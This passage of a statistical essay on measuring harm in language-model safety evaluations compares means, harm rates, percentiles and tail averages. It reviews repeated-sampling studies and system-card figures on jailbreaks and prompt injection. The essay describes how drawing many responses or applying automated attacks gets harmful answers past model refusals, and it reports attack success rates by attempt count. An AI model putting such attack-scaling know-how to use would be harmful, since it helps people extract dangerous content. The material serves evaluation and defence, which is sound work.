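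The striking disagreement came from a different experiment, which tested how well 12 models follow instructions. Leaderboards often rank models by mean win rate, which is how often a model beats the others, regardless of the margin. Flan-T5 came fifth or sixth by this measure, depending on how Nitsure and colleagues combined the eight quality metrics. It came last by second-order dominance because its bad answers were very bad.

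This is good evidence against counting wins, but weaker evidence for preferring tail averages to percentiles. The first-order test, which uses percentiles, also ranked Flan-T5 near the bottom, in eleventh place, when applied to the merged metrics. The scores come from 5,000 different test items, so they provide little evidence about repeated responses to one prompt.

Nitsure and colleagues also found the ED score's flaw in real data. They note that ranking by the mean and standard deviation is inconsistent with second-order dominance. For threatening language after non-toxic prompts, with the prompt and continuation scored together, such a ranking swapped Llama 2 13B with 70B and MPT with Falcon. A simple repair from their list of alternatives is to use only the deviations on the harmful side of the mean. With a yes/no judge and a harm rate of p, the mean plus the average of these deviations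 is p + p(1 − p), which rises with p all the way to 1.

### What percentiles have in their favour

Another reason specialists in financial risk prefer tail averages is that the tail average of a total is never more than the sum of the separate tail averages. Percentiles can break this rule. Suppose a user sends model C's prompt twice and adds up the two harm scores. The 95th percentile of each response is 0, but the chance of at least one complete answer is now 7.84%, so the 95th percentile of the total is 1. A bank could use this effect to hide a risk by dividing it into parts. The tail average is 0.8 for each response and 1.03 for the total, which is less than the sum of 1.6.

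Percentiles are robust to a few scoring errors. Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 responses, all of them refusals, and the judge mistakenly gives 10 of them a score of 1. The 95th percentile is still 0, whereas the average over the worst 5% rises to 0.2 and the maximum to 1. But the 95th percentile would also be 0 if those 10 responses really were complete harmful answers, because it doesn't depend on how high the top 5% of scores are. Robustness is a good argument for percentiles when the judge is unreliable, but having a person read the 10 responses is usually a better remedy.

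Percentiles are also easy to check against new data, a process banks call backtesting. If an evaluator reports a 95th percentile of 0.5, about 50 or fewer of the next 1,000 responses should score above 0.5. To check a tail average, an evaluator has to find the tail and then measure how severe its responses are, which leaves only about 50 useful scores out of the 1,000. This is a bigger problem for banks, which get only one set of losses per day, than for evaluators, who can keep sampling as long as the model stays available and the budget lasts. Harm scores also stop at 1, so a single extreme response can't dominate the average the way a single extreme loss can.

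### What developers publish

AI developers mostly publish rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, uses the "safe completion rate" as its main measure for difficult conversations. This is the share of cases in which the model does nothing OpenAI's safety policies disallow, which equals one minus the harm rate.

For multi-turn attacks, OpenAI reports a "worst-case defender success rate", in which the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe help in all n attempts. This is one minus the at-least-once rate, but each attempt is a conversation in which the attacker adapts to the model's answers, rather than another sample from a fixed prompt. The graders give worse scores to responses that could meaningfully help with a harmful request, but the published measure reflects only whether every attempt stayed safe.

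The same system card uses a per-query average for indirect prompt injection, where someone hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. The defence's success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If each query independently carried the same risk, the chance of at least one failure in 100 queries would have fallen from 98% to 19%. That is a large improvement, but a 19% chance of failure sounds much less reassuring than a 99.79% success rate.

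Anthropic has published attack success rates by number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes tests of prompt injections against the model while it operated a computer through a graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, it was 57.1% by the 200th attempt. In a restricted coding environment, it was 0% even after 200 attempts.

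These figures show why the formula needs a separate harm rate for each prompt. With a constant 17.8% chance per attempt, the at-least-once rate would have passed 98% by the 21st attempt, but it was still below 80% at the 200th. The most likely explanation is that the figures average over some attacks that succeed quickly and others that almost never succeed.

OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of medical advice released in 2025, comes closer to reporting severity. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 health conversations, with scoring criteria written by physicians. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's o3 model had an average score of 0.60. HealthBench also has a worst-at-k measure, the lowest of k scores for the same question, which is equivalent to the maximum of k when harm is scored instead of quality. When OpenAI asked each question 16 times, the worst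 score could be a third below the average, according to TechRound. For 16 independent answers, the median of the worst score is at about the 4th percentile of quality, so this measure is close to a 95th percentile of harm. However, HealthBench measures the quality of medical answers, so a low score may mean that an answer was incomplete rather than dangerous.

Developers don't always give the worst-case figure when they announce progress. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) describes the new model's performance on an aggregate of health evaluations. It also reports that the share of health responses with at least one flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months, but it gives no worst-at-k score.

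## Estimating a percentile from a limited number of responses

The calculations for models A, B and C assumed that the evaluator knew each model's exact distribution of harm scores. In practice the evaluator has only a sample of perhaps 20 or 1,000 responses. A high percentile is harder to estimate from a sample than a mean or a harm rate, because it depends on the few responses with the highest scores.

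### Nine definitions of a sample percentile

To find a percentile, the evaluator first sorts the scores from lowest to highest. Statisticians call the sorted scores order statistics. By the definition used so far, the 95th percentile of 20 scores is the 19th score. Of 10 scores, it is the 10th, which is the maximum.

Statistical software often uses another rule. SAS's *Sample quantiles* (2017) describes nine definitions that Hyndman and Fan collected from common packages in 1996. Three round to a position in the sorted list, and six interpolate linearly between neighbouring scores. The table applies five rules to two invented samples. One is the 20 scores from the first section, whose highest two are 0.75 and 1. The other has 10 scores, from nine refusals and one complete harmful answer.

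| Rule | Position in the sorted list of n scores | 20 scores | 10 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score that 95% do not exceed | 0.95n, rounded up | 0.75 | 1 |
| SAS default | The same, but averaged with the next score if 0.95n is a whole number | 0.875 | 1 |
| R and NumPy default | 0.95(n − 1) + 1 | 0.7625 | 0.55 |
| Excel's PERCENTILE.EXC | 0.95(n + 1) | 0.9875 | Error |
| Hyndman and Fan's recommendation | 0.95(n + ⅓) + ⅓ | 0.9125 | 1 |

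Two evaluators with the same 10 responses could therefore report different 95th percentiles, 1 and 0.55, even though no response scored 0.55. SAS (2021) describes a programmer who asked why his SAS program and a colleague's R program gave different quantiles for fewer than 10 observations. *Quartiles in Elementary Statistics* found five different definitions of a quartile in five popular tools, including Excel and a pocket calculator. The problem mostly disappears in large samples. With 1,000 responses, every rule in the table gives a value between the 950th and 951st scores, which are usually close together.

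The rules differ partly because they correct for bias in different ways. If scores vary continuously, the kth lowest of n sampled scores is higher than a fraction k/(n + 1) of the model's responses, on average. The 19th of 20 scores is therefore at about the 90th percentile on average, not the 95th, and it falls below the true 95th percentile in 74% of samples. This happens in 62% of samples with 100 responses and 54% with 1,000, so the bias can distort a comparison between models with different sample counts. Excel's rule corrects the average position, while Hyndman and Fan's preferred rule is designed to be too low about as often as it is too high. But none of these rules can return more than the highest score in the sample, which may be far below the worst the model can do.

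### How many responses it takes to reach the tail

The chance that n independent responses all miss the top 5% of the distribution is 0.95ⁿ. Gehman and colleagues drew 25 responses per prompt, which gives a 28% chance of missing the top 5% and a 72% chance of including at least one response from it. An evaluator needs 59 responses to raise the latter chance to 95%.

| Percentile | Chance that 25 responses include one from beyond it | Responses needed for a 95% chance |
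|---|---|---|
| 90th | 93% | 29 |
| 95th | 72% | 59 |
| 99th | 22% | 299 |
| 99.9th | 2% | 2,995 |

These are the minimum sample sizes for seeing any responses from the tail. A sample of 59 contains about three responses from the top 5%, too few to show how scores vary there. Even 1,000 responses include only about 50 from the top 5% and 10 from the top 1%.

### How much the estimate varies

When scores vary continuously, there is a standard formula for the precision of a sample percentile. *Asymptotic Distribution and Simultaneous Confidence Bands for Ratios of Quantile Functions* (2017) quotes it from a 1946 theorem by the statistician Harald Cramér. In a large sample, the estimate of the q-quantile x is approximately normally distributed around the true value, with variance

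q(1 − q) / (n f(x)²),

where f(x) is the density at x, meaning how thickly the scores lie around that point.

The share of sampled responses that score x or less has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n), which is an error in the height of the exceedance curve. The formula divides this by the curve's steepness, f(x), to convert it into an error in the score. A small error in height that hardly moves the percentile where the curve is steep will move it a long way where the curve is nearly flat.

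The two invented models with evenly spread scores from an earlier section have 95th percentiles of 0.38 and 0.64. The densities at those points are 2.5 and 0.83, so with 100 responses the standard errors are 0.009 and 0.026, which are easily small enough to tell the models apart.

Safety evaluators are more likely to encounter a model that almost always refuses. Suppose 94% of its responses are refusals, which score 0, and the scores of the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its 95th percentile is 0.17, and the density of scores there is 0.06. With 1,000 responses, the formula gives a standard error of 0.115, and reducing that to 0.01 would take about 132,000 responses. The mean of the same 1,000 scores would be about 0.030, with a standard error of 0.004.

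The normal approximation also gets worse for more extreme percentiles. *Sharp moderate and large deviations for sample quantiles* (2023) shows that its accuracy for quantile q with n responses depends on n × q(1 − q). By that measure, the approximation is as accurate for a median with 100 responses as for a 95th percentile with about 530 or a 99th with about 2,500.

### When scores are clustered

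Cramér's theorem requires a positive density at the percentile. A judge that scores on a five-step scale doesn't provide one, because its scores take only five values. A classifier whose probabilities are nearly all close to 0 or 1 causes almost as much trouble. The density is close to zero in the gap between two clusters, so the formula gives a very large variance for a percentile that falls there, and a percentile that falls on a cluster has no finite density to use.

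Drawing more responses doesn't always make a percentile estimate more accurate. Gribkova, Wang and Zitikis (2025) point out in *Fundamentals of non-parametric statistical inference for integrated quantiles* that a sample quantile is consistent, meaning that it settles on the true value as the sample grows, only if the true quantiles don't jump at that level. Suppose a model gives a complete harmful answer (scored 1) exactly 5% of the time and otherwise refuses (scored 0). Its 95th percentile is 0, but any higher percentile is 1. In very large samples, the estimated 95th percentile is 0 about half the time and 1 the other half, and drawing still more responses doesn't change this.

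Rates close to 5% cause similar trouble in samples of ordinary size. Suppose the judge answers only yes or no, and the evaluator draws 100 responses and reports the 95th score in order. That score is 1 if at least six responses are harmful. The number of harmful responses follows a binomial distribution, which gives these results:

| True harm rate | True 95th percentile | Chance of reporting a percentile of 1 | Standard error of the estimated harm rate |
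|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 2% | 1.4 points |
| 4% | 0 | 21% | 2.0 points |
| 5% | 0 | 38% | 2.2 points |
| 6% | 1 | 56% | 2.4 points |
| 8% | 1 | 82% | 2.7 points |
| 10% | 1 | 94% | 3.0 points |

At a true rate of 4%, the evaluator wrongly reports 1, the maximum possible harm, in 21% of runs. At 6%, where 1 is the correct answer, the evaluator reports it in only 56% of runs. If two evaluators each test a model with a true rate of 5%, one will report 0 and the other 1 in 47% of cases. With 1,000 responses, the error rate falls to about 5% of runs at a true rate of 4% and about 10% at 6%.

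The estimated harm rate comes from the same responses, but one more harmful response in 100 always raises it by one percentage point, whether the count goes from two to three or from five to six. This estimate is also imprecise. If two models have true rates of 4% and 6%, the safer one will look worse in about a fifth of comparisons using 100 responses per model.

*Mid-quantile regression for discrete responses* (2019) describes "mid-quantiles", which smooth out the jumps by counting only half the probability at each score and then interpolating between scores. Sample mid-quantiles are consistent and approximately normal even when the scores are discrete. For a yes/no judge, however, the mid-quantile at the 95% level is just the harm rate plus 0.9, as long as the harm rate is above zero and no more than 10%. A model that refuses 96% of the time therefore gets 0.94, which is harder to interpret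 than its harm rate of 4%.

Tail averages can be estimated under weaker conditions than percentiles. According to Gribkova and colleagues, a sample tail average is consistent even where the quantiles jump. It is also approximately normal even when the distribution has no density, as long as the quantiles don't jump at the edge of the tail. For the model with a 5% harm rate, the average over the worst 5% converges to 1 as the sample grows.

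The sample tail average is also biased. Gribkova and colleagues prove an identity which implies that its expected value is never above the true value and is usually below it. For example, Model C, which gives complete answers 4% of the time, has a true tail average of 0.8 over the worst 5% of responses. The estimate averages 0.56 with 20 responses and 0.72 with 100.

### A confidence interval from the sorted scores

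An evaluator can put a confidence interval around a percentile without knowing how the scores are distributed. With 100 responses whose scores vary continuously, each response has a 95% chance of scoring below the model's true 95th percentile, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution whatever the shape of the score distribution. That number is between 90 and 98 with probability 95.1%. When it is, the 90th-lowest score is below the true percentile and the 99th-lowest is above it, so these two scores are the ends of a 95% confidence interval. If scores cluster at certain values, the interval covers the true percentile at least as often.

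With 1,000 responses ranked from lowest to highest score, the 95% confidence interval for the 95th percentile runs from the 936th score to the 965th. With fewer than 59 responses, even the highest score is not a safe upper limit at 95% confidence, because there is more than a 5% chance that the whole sample missed the top 5%. The upper limit must then be 1, the top of the scale.

For a yes/no judge, this interval shows how little information the percentile provides. If two to ten of 100 responses are harmful, the 90th score is 0 and the 99th is 1, so the interval covers the entire scale. If five are harmful, a standard 95% interval for the harm rate runs from 1.6% to 11.3%, which is wide but still excludes most of the scale.

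Researchers often use the bootstrap instead. They repeatedly draw samples of the same size, with replacement, from the scores they already have, calculate the percentile of each sample, and use the spread of the results as the margin of error. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses the bootstrap for percentiles because the variance formula requires an estimate of the density. Its data came from thousands of prompts and it went no higher than the 90th percentile, so there were still hundreds of scores above that point.

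The bootstrap is unreliable near the top of a small sample because it can't produce a score higher than the sample's maximum. With 20 continuous scores, the maximum is below the true 95th percentile 36% of the time, so a 95% bootstrap interval misses the true value at least that often. About 64% of the resamples also contain the original maximum, so many of the results are the same number. When scores are clustered, the results may not vary at all. For example, twenty responses from model C contain no harmful answer 44% of the time. Every resample then consists of zeros, and the bootstrap gives a percentile of 0 with no uncertainty.

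### When none of 1,024 responses is harmful

If a sample contains no harmful responses, we can put an upper limit on how often the model gives them, though we can't conclude that it never does. Scholten and colleagues propose two such limits, which differ greatly for a sample of 1,024 responses, the number they drew in their experiment with harmful requests.

The first is the Clopper-Pearson bound, for judges that answer yes or no. Here it is the harm rate at which the chance of seeing no harmful response in n attempts falls to 5%:

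1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 1,024 responses this is 0.29%. A quick approximation is 3/n.

The second bound uses the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which limits the whole exceedance curve at once. With 95% confidence, the true probability of scoring above x is no more than the share of the sample above x plus

ε = √(ln(1/0.05) / (2n)),

for every x from 0 to 1. With 1,024 responses, ε is 3.8 percentage points. If no response in the sample is harmful, the DKW bound on the harm rate is therefore 3.8%, which is 13 times the Clopper-Pearson figure. The evaluator would need about 176,000 harmless responses to bring the DKW bound down to 0.29%.

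With the wider margin, the evaluator can choose the threshold after seeing the scores, or report the whole curve. A single Clopper-Pearson bound is valid only for a threshold chosen in advance. But a five-step scale has only four thresholds, so the evaluator can calculate a Clopper-Pearson bound for each at 98.75% confidence, and all four will hold together with at least 95% confidence. If none of the 1,024 responses exceeded a threshold, its bound is 0.43%, still far below 3.8%.

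The DKW margin is also expensive for percentiles. To get an upper limit on the 95th percentile from 1,024 responses, an evaluator who uses the binomial method can take the 985th score. With the DKW inequality it has to be the 1,012th. For the 99th percentile, the DKW inequality gives no limit below 1, because 99% plus 3.8% is more than the whole sample. The table shows how many responses each method needs before the highest score in the sample can serve as an upper limit, at 95% confidence:

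| Percentile | Binomial method | DKW inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 90th | 29 | 150 |
| 95th | 59 | 600 |
| 99th | 299 | 14,979 |
| 99.9th | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |

### Tighter bounds on the whole curve

The DKW inequality gives a wider margin than necessary in the tail because it uses the same margin everywhere. With 1,024 responses, the standard error of the share below a given score is 1.6 percentage points at the median but only 0.7 at the 95th percentile and 0.3 at the 99th. Snell and colleagues use this difference in quantile risk control. They calculate a lower bound on the share of cases below each sorted score, then use those bounds to get an upper limit for the mean, any percentile or any tail average.

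They get a tighter curve by using the Berk-Jones statistic, which accounts for the exact distribution of the share below each sorted score, so its margin narrows towards the ends. They also introduce a truncated version for people who care only about the upper end. It ignores the lower scores and applies the whole allowance for error to the rest.

Snell and colleagues tested these bounds on a program that lists the objects in photographs, with a loss that measures its mistakes. For a single percentile of the loss, the DKW limit was 0.287 and the Berk-Jones limit was 0.179, while the actual value on new photographs was between 0.13 and 0.15. The tightest limit, 0.166, came from one sorted score chosen for that percentile, as in the binomial method. An evaluator who will report only one percentile, chosen in advance, therefore doesn't need a bound on the whole curve. For a tail average, the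 DKW limit was 1, which is uninformative. The Berk-Jones limit was 0.453, and the truncated version was 0.419, twice the actual value of 0.21.

In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) applied the method to language models to help developers choose the standing instructions that a chatbot receives with every question. In their example, a company has 25 candidate sets of instructions and wants 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of responses have a toxicity score below 0.05. For one candidate, the binomial method needs at least 39 responses to give any limit on the 92.5th percentile. If all 25 limits must hold together, dividing the 5% allowance for error equally among them raises the minimum to 80 responses per candidate.

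Zollo and colleagues stress that the test data must be independent draws from the distribution the model will be used on. Sampling one prompt repeatedly gives independent draws, but the guarantee then covers only that prompt, with the same model and sampling settings.

Chen and colleagues argue that even the Berk-Jones limits are too cautious, because they hold for every possible summary of the curve at once and most users want only one. They estimate the chosen summary as a weighted sum of the sorted scores, known as an L-statistic, and add a margin based on the normal distribution. In their toxicity experiments with Llama 2 7B, all the methods kept the tail average below its target, and the L-statistic method came closest to the target. Its advantage grew further into the tail. But its guarantee is exact only in the limit of an infinitely large sample.

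In small samples this guarantee can fail. In *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) used 200 losses to set each limit and 500 new ones to check it, and repeated this 1,000 times. The limits were supposed to hold in at least 90% of trials, but the L-statistic limits on a tail average held in about 84% on all three tasks. The truncated Berk-Jones limits held in every trial, which suggests that they were much looser than necessary.

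Shi and colleagues' own method avoids the normal approximation. It works as follows:

1. Sort the n scores already collected. They divide the scale into n + 1 bins.
2. Imagine m new scores from the same distribution. Every way of dividing them among the bins is equally likely. With two old scores and two new ones, for example, there are six possible divisions, each with probability 1/6.
3. For each division, or for a large random selection of them, move every new score up to the top of its bin and calculate the percentile or tail average.
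4. Report a value that at least 90% of the results do not exceed, or 95% for a stricter limit.

In the trials, these limits held between 90% and 96% of the time. On a photograph task, the researchers adjusted the program to keep its average loss over the worst 20% of cases below 0.4. The actual figure differed from that target by an average of 0.325 with the truncated Berk-Jones limit and 0.082 with the new method. The guarantee still holds when scores are tied, as harm scores usually are, but the proof that the limits become as tight as possible assumes continuous scores.

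The basic guarantee covers only the next m scores. An appendix extends it to the model's whole distribution by letting m grow without limit. (The formula there uses the bottom of each bin, apparently by mistake, since only the top gives a safe upper limit.) The extension offers no advantage for a single percentile, because it then reduces to the binomial method.

The extended method's advantage is a tighter bound on tail averages. If all 1,024 responses score 0, the DKW curve still allows 3.8% of the model's responses to score 1, so the average over the worst 5% could be as high as 0.76. The extended method, using the top of each bin, limits that average to 0.06.

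## What repeated-sampling experiments have found

How often a percentile reveals or hides something important in real models, rather than invented ones, depends on how their harmful responses are distributed. Several researchers have measured this by sending the same prompts many times. Scholten and colleagues did so in 2024, in the experiment described earlier. Angell and colleagues later collected more than 15 million responses from five models. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, sampled responses both to plain harmful requests and to requests altered by automated attacks. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, adapted a method that engineers use to find weak points in electronics and called the result APST.

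| Study | Models | Prompts | Responses per prompt | Judge | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholten and colleagues | Phi-1.5, Vicuna 7B, Mistral 7B | 100 from JailbreakBench | 1,024 | HarmBench classifier's probability | One greedy response |
| Angell and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Phi-4, Olmo 3 7B | 313 from StrongREJECT | 10,000 | StrongREJECT on five steps, harmful from 0.75 | One greedy response |
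| Beyer and colleagues | Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, and versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with added defences | 100 from HarmBench | 1,000 for plain requests, usually 50 for altered ones | StrongREJECT, harmful above 0.5 | One response, greedy or sampled |
| Broadwater | GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3N E4B | 90 from AIR-BENCH | 20 to 100, depending on temperature | GPT-4o mini, which assigns labels | Three responses at temperature 0 |

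JailbreakBench is a collection of harmful requests, and AIR-BENCH is a benchmark organised by risk categories from regulations and policies. Most of the models tested are small, and all are old by the standards of late 2026, so the experiments are better evidence about how the summaries behave than about how dangerous today's leading models are.

### More responses, more prompts with a harmful answer

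Angell and colleagues sent plain requests, with no attempt to trick the model, and sampled at temperature 1. They then counted the queries that drew at least one harmful response:

| Model | One greedy response | At least one of 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

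With greedy decoding, Olmo gave a harmful answer to one of 313 queries and Llama 3.1 8B to five. An evaluator who stopped there would have reported that both models refuse almost every query. After 10,000 attempts, Llama had given a harmful answer to about three-quarters of the queries and Olmo to fewer than a fifth.

The at-least-once rate never falls as the sample grows, so some increase was certain. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) concede in *Tail-Aware Adversarial Attacks*, an earlier version of the same paper, that such measures raise success rates "by definition". The informative results are the size of the increase and how much it differs between models.

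The right-hand column counts a query even if only one of its 10,000 responses was harmful. The harm rate for such a query is probably around 0.01%, far too low to affect its 95th percentile. Angell and colleagues conclude that harmful responses can be so rare that they appear only over thousands of samples. This strongly supports drawing more responses, or using importance sampling, the more efficient method they later developed, but it gives little support for using the 95th percentile.

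Beyer and colleagues also tested plain requests. These are their results for two models at temperature 0.7:

| Responses per prompt | Gemma 3 1B: at-least-once rate | Llama 3.1 8B: at-least-once rate | Gemma 3 1B: average maximum score | Llama 3.1 8B: average maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 12% | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 19% | 31% | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 32% | 44% | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 45% | 61% | 0.45 | 0.51 |

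As with Anthropic's prompt-injection figures, the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer rises much more slowly than it would if every prompt carried the same risk, because some prompts draw harmful answers more often than others. If every prompt had drawn harmful answers 12% of the time, Llama would have reached 72% after 10 responses instead of 31%.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports a similar rise when researchers repeated unchanged prompts 100 times. In one result, the success rate was 100% because a judge that searched for refusal phrases found at least one answer without such a phrase for every request. This result calls for caution, since some of those answers were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

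### Is greedy decoding to blame?

A comparison between one greedy response and the worst of 10,000 changes both the decoding rule and the number of responses. Beyer and colleagues' figures show the effect of each. On plain requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful greedy response to 16% of prompts. At temperature 0.7, a single response was harmful for 12% of prompts, and at least one of 1,000 responses was harmful for 61%. Switching from greedy decoding to sampling did not raise the figure, so the whole increase came from drawing more responses.

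Their other experiments support the same conclusion. Averaged over all of them, greedy responses were harmful 16.43% of the time and single sampled responses 14.07%. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.063), and its direction was the opposite of what critics of greedy decoding would expect.

This seems to conflict with Scholten and colleagues' finding that mean harm over 1,024 responses was higher than the greedy score for all three of their models. But they showed that result for a single query, while Beyer and colleagues averaged over many. Greedy decoding can understate harm when the greedy response is a refusal but many sampled responses comply. It can also overstate harm, because if a model complies with a request in 70% of its responses, its greedy response may well be harmful. Over a large set of prompts these errors can roughly cancel, so greedy decoding may give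 a reasonable average harm rate while being badly wrong about individual prompts.

Scholten and colleagues also tested the three models on the rest of JailbreakBench and calculated an upper confidence limit on the harm rate for each query. They concluded that none of the models was robust under sampling, although the models generally appeared robust under greedy decoding. Neither part of the experiment used a high percentile, and in the single-query comparison the harm showed up in the mean.

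Their work on unlearning comes closer to showing a weakness in the mean. For two methods of making a model forget information, the average leakage over many responses matched that of the greedy response, but the standard deviation was considerable. An evaluator who saw only the mean would not have known that some responses leaked much more than others. However, the scores measured how closely a response matched the correct answer, so they can't be used to estimate how often the same thing happens with harmful requests.

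The number of responses an evaluator needs depends on the question. Larsen estimated that classifying a prompt from a single response gives the wrong result for 7.6% of prompts. Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt for benchmarks, which gave 95% agreement, and at least 10 for deployment decisions, which gave 98%. These sample sizes are far smaller than 10,000 because Larsen was classifying prompts by how models respond to them, not looking for rare exceptions. If a prompt has a harm rate of 1%, ten responses will all be harmless 90% of the time.

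### Three responses or a hundred

Broadwater's baseline was closer to a fair comparison, because it used the same prompts and temperature (0) as the main test and differed mainly in the number of responses, with three per prompt instead of 100. The judge labelled each response as safe and coherent, harmful, failing to refuse, gibberish, or both harmful and gibberish. The baseline gave 1 point for a safe and coherent response, half a point for a failure to refuse and nothing for the rest. The main test counted every label except "safe and coherent" as a failure.

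Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 on the baseline and GPT-OSS 20B scored 0.989, so they looked almost equally safe. In the main test, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that shallow evaluation can hide important differences between models.

Part of the contrast comes from the scoring. Most of Gemma's failures were failures to refuse, which lost half a point on the baseline but counted as full failures in the main test. Applying the baseline's scoring to the label shares from the main test gives 0.876 for Gemma and 0.924 for GPT-OSS. This gap is wider than the one between their baseline scores (0.978 and 0.989), but much narrower than the one between their failure rates (19.5% and 7.8%).

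The rest of the contrast is harder to explain. Gemma's baseline score was about 0.10 higher than the score implied by the main test, and something other than the number of responses per prompt must have changed between the two phases. An average over three responses per prompt is less precise than an average over 100, but it has the same expected value. With 90 prompts and three responses each, the standard error for Gemma should be less than 0.02.

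A companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), makes a stronger claim that has the same problem. It states that estimated failure probabilities increased with the number of responses, and that shallow evaluation systematically underestimates the risk. But the share of failures in a random sample is correct on average at any sample size. The share of prompts with at least one failure does rise with more responses. The fuller paper says more carefully that the estimates "continue to shift and stabilize" as responses accumulate.

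The companion paper's baseline results show that three responses per prompt can reveal a large difference between models. One of the four models failed in about 32% of its responses, and the other three failed in roughly 7% to 11%. The main advantage of drawing 100 responses is that an evaluator can then tell a prompt that fails 5% of the time from one that fails 30% of the time, which isn't possible with only three.

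The definition of failure also greatly affected the comparison. When only harmful responses count as failures, Gemma's failure rate is 5.4% and GPT-OSS's is 1.3%, a ratio of about 4. Adding failures to refuse raises the rates to 19.5% and 1.7%, a ratio of about 11. Adding gibberish, which GPT-OSS produced in 6% of its responses and Gemma in none, lowers the ratio to 2.5. Broadwater found these differences using average rates, without reporting a percentile.

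### Comparing a mean with a percentile

To test whether a high percentile shows risks that the mean misses, researchers would have to calculate both from the same responses. Beyer and colleagues came closest in the 2025 version of their paper, where they plotted the mean, median and 95th percentile of the harm scores for four models at successive stages of an attack. But they didn't report the plotted values, and they used the plots to make a different point. The distributions also appear to pool responses to many prompts, in which case a high 95th percentile could come from a few prompts that always draw harmful answers.

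The different point was about the shape of the distributions, and it bears directly on how useful percentiles are. The scores often fell into two or three clusters:

- refusals, scoring below 0.1
- answers that complied but were incomplete or irrelevant, scoring about 0.3 to 0.5
- harmful answers, scoring above 0.5

With scores like these, the 95th percentile jumps much as it does on a five-step scale. Suppose a model refuses 93% of the time, gives irrelevant answers 3% of the time and harmful answers 4% of the time. Its 95th percentile is in the middle cluster, at perhaps 0.4. If harmful answers rise to 6% and irrelevant ones fall to 1%, the 95th percentile jumps to the top cluster, although the model still refuses 93% of the time.

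Beyer and colleagues also found that the attack they studied most closely worked mainly by reducing refusals. For three of the four models, the share of non-refusing responses that were seriously harmful stayed almost constant. The mean and the harm rate then rise together as refusals become rarer, so the mean represents the change fairly. A percentile adds more information when compliant answers become more harmful while the refusal rate stays the same, which these attacks seldom achieved.

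Their results for plain requests hint at one risk that the mean does not show. With one response per prompt, the average maximum is the mean harm, which was 0.16 for Gemma 3 1B and 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B. Yet 12% of Llama's responses scored above 0.5, compared with 7% of Gemma's. Gemma must have given more responses with low or middling scores, which made up for having fewer harmful ones. With only 100 prompts, a gap of five percentage points could easily be due to chance. If the gap is real, the mean misses a difference in serious harm, but the harm rate is enough to show it.

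Angell and colleagues already have the data for a much better test. They collected 10,000 scores per query on a five-step scale, for a total of 3.13 million per model. For each query, they could calculate the mean and the 95th percentile, then count how often a low mean accompanies a high percentile and how often the two summaries rank a pair of models differently. They instead published the share of queries with at least one harmful response, which doesn't measure how often the mean and the percentile disagree.

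### Why more sampling can reverse a ranking

Both Angell and colleagues and Beyer and colleagues report pairs of models whose ranking reversed as the number of responses grew. These reversals result from how each model's harmful responses are spread across prompts, and they don't prove that averages mislead.

With yes/no scores and a single prompt, the ranking of two models cannot reverse, because the model with the higher harm rate also has the higher at-least-once rate for every k. The order may change in a small sample, but only by chance.

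Across many prompts, the order can change. In another invented example, model D always gives a harmful response to 10% of the prompts and never to the others, while model E gives a harmful response 2% of the time on every prompt.

| Summary, averaged over prompts | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm (the harm rate) | 10% | 2% |
| At-least-once rate in 5 responses | 10% | 9.6% |
| At-least-once rate in 6 responses | 10% | 11.4% |
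| At-least-once rate in 50 responses | 10% | 64% |
| 95th percentile | 0.10 | 0 |

Model D's at-least-once rate never rises, because extra attempts produce harmful answers only to prompts already counted. Model E's rises with every attempt, because any prompt that has not yet drawn a harmful answer still can, and it passes Model D's between five and six responses. In general, the average at-least-once rate equals the mean harm rate when k is 1 and approaches the share of prompts that can ever draw a harmful answer as k grows. A model with a low mean can therefore overtake one with a high mean if its harmful answers are spread across more prompts.

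Both rankings are correct. Someone who sends one randomly chosen prompt once is five times as likely to get a harmful answer from model D as from model E, but someone willing to try 50 times is far more likely to get one from model E.

The 95th percentile ranks the models in the same order as the mean here, so it doesn't show the reversal. With yes/no scores, its average over prompts is the share of prompts with a harm rate above 5%. This is 10% for model D and zero for model E, even though 64% of E's prompts yield a harmful answer within 50 attempts. If E's harm rate were 6% instead of 2%, the 95th percentile would be 1 for every prompt. E's average would then be ten times D's, although its mean harm rate would still be lower.

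When scores have more than two levels, the mean and the expected maximum can rank models differently even on a single prompt. A model that always scores 0.1 has a higher mean than the earlier model C, which scores 1 in 4% of its responses and 0 in the rest. But over 25 responses, C's expected maximum is 0.64, compared with 0.1 for the other model. This kind of reversal comes from differences in severity, which yes/no scores don't measure.

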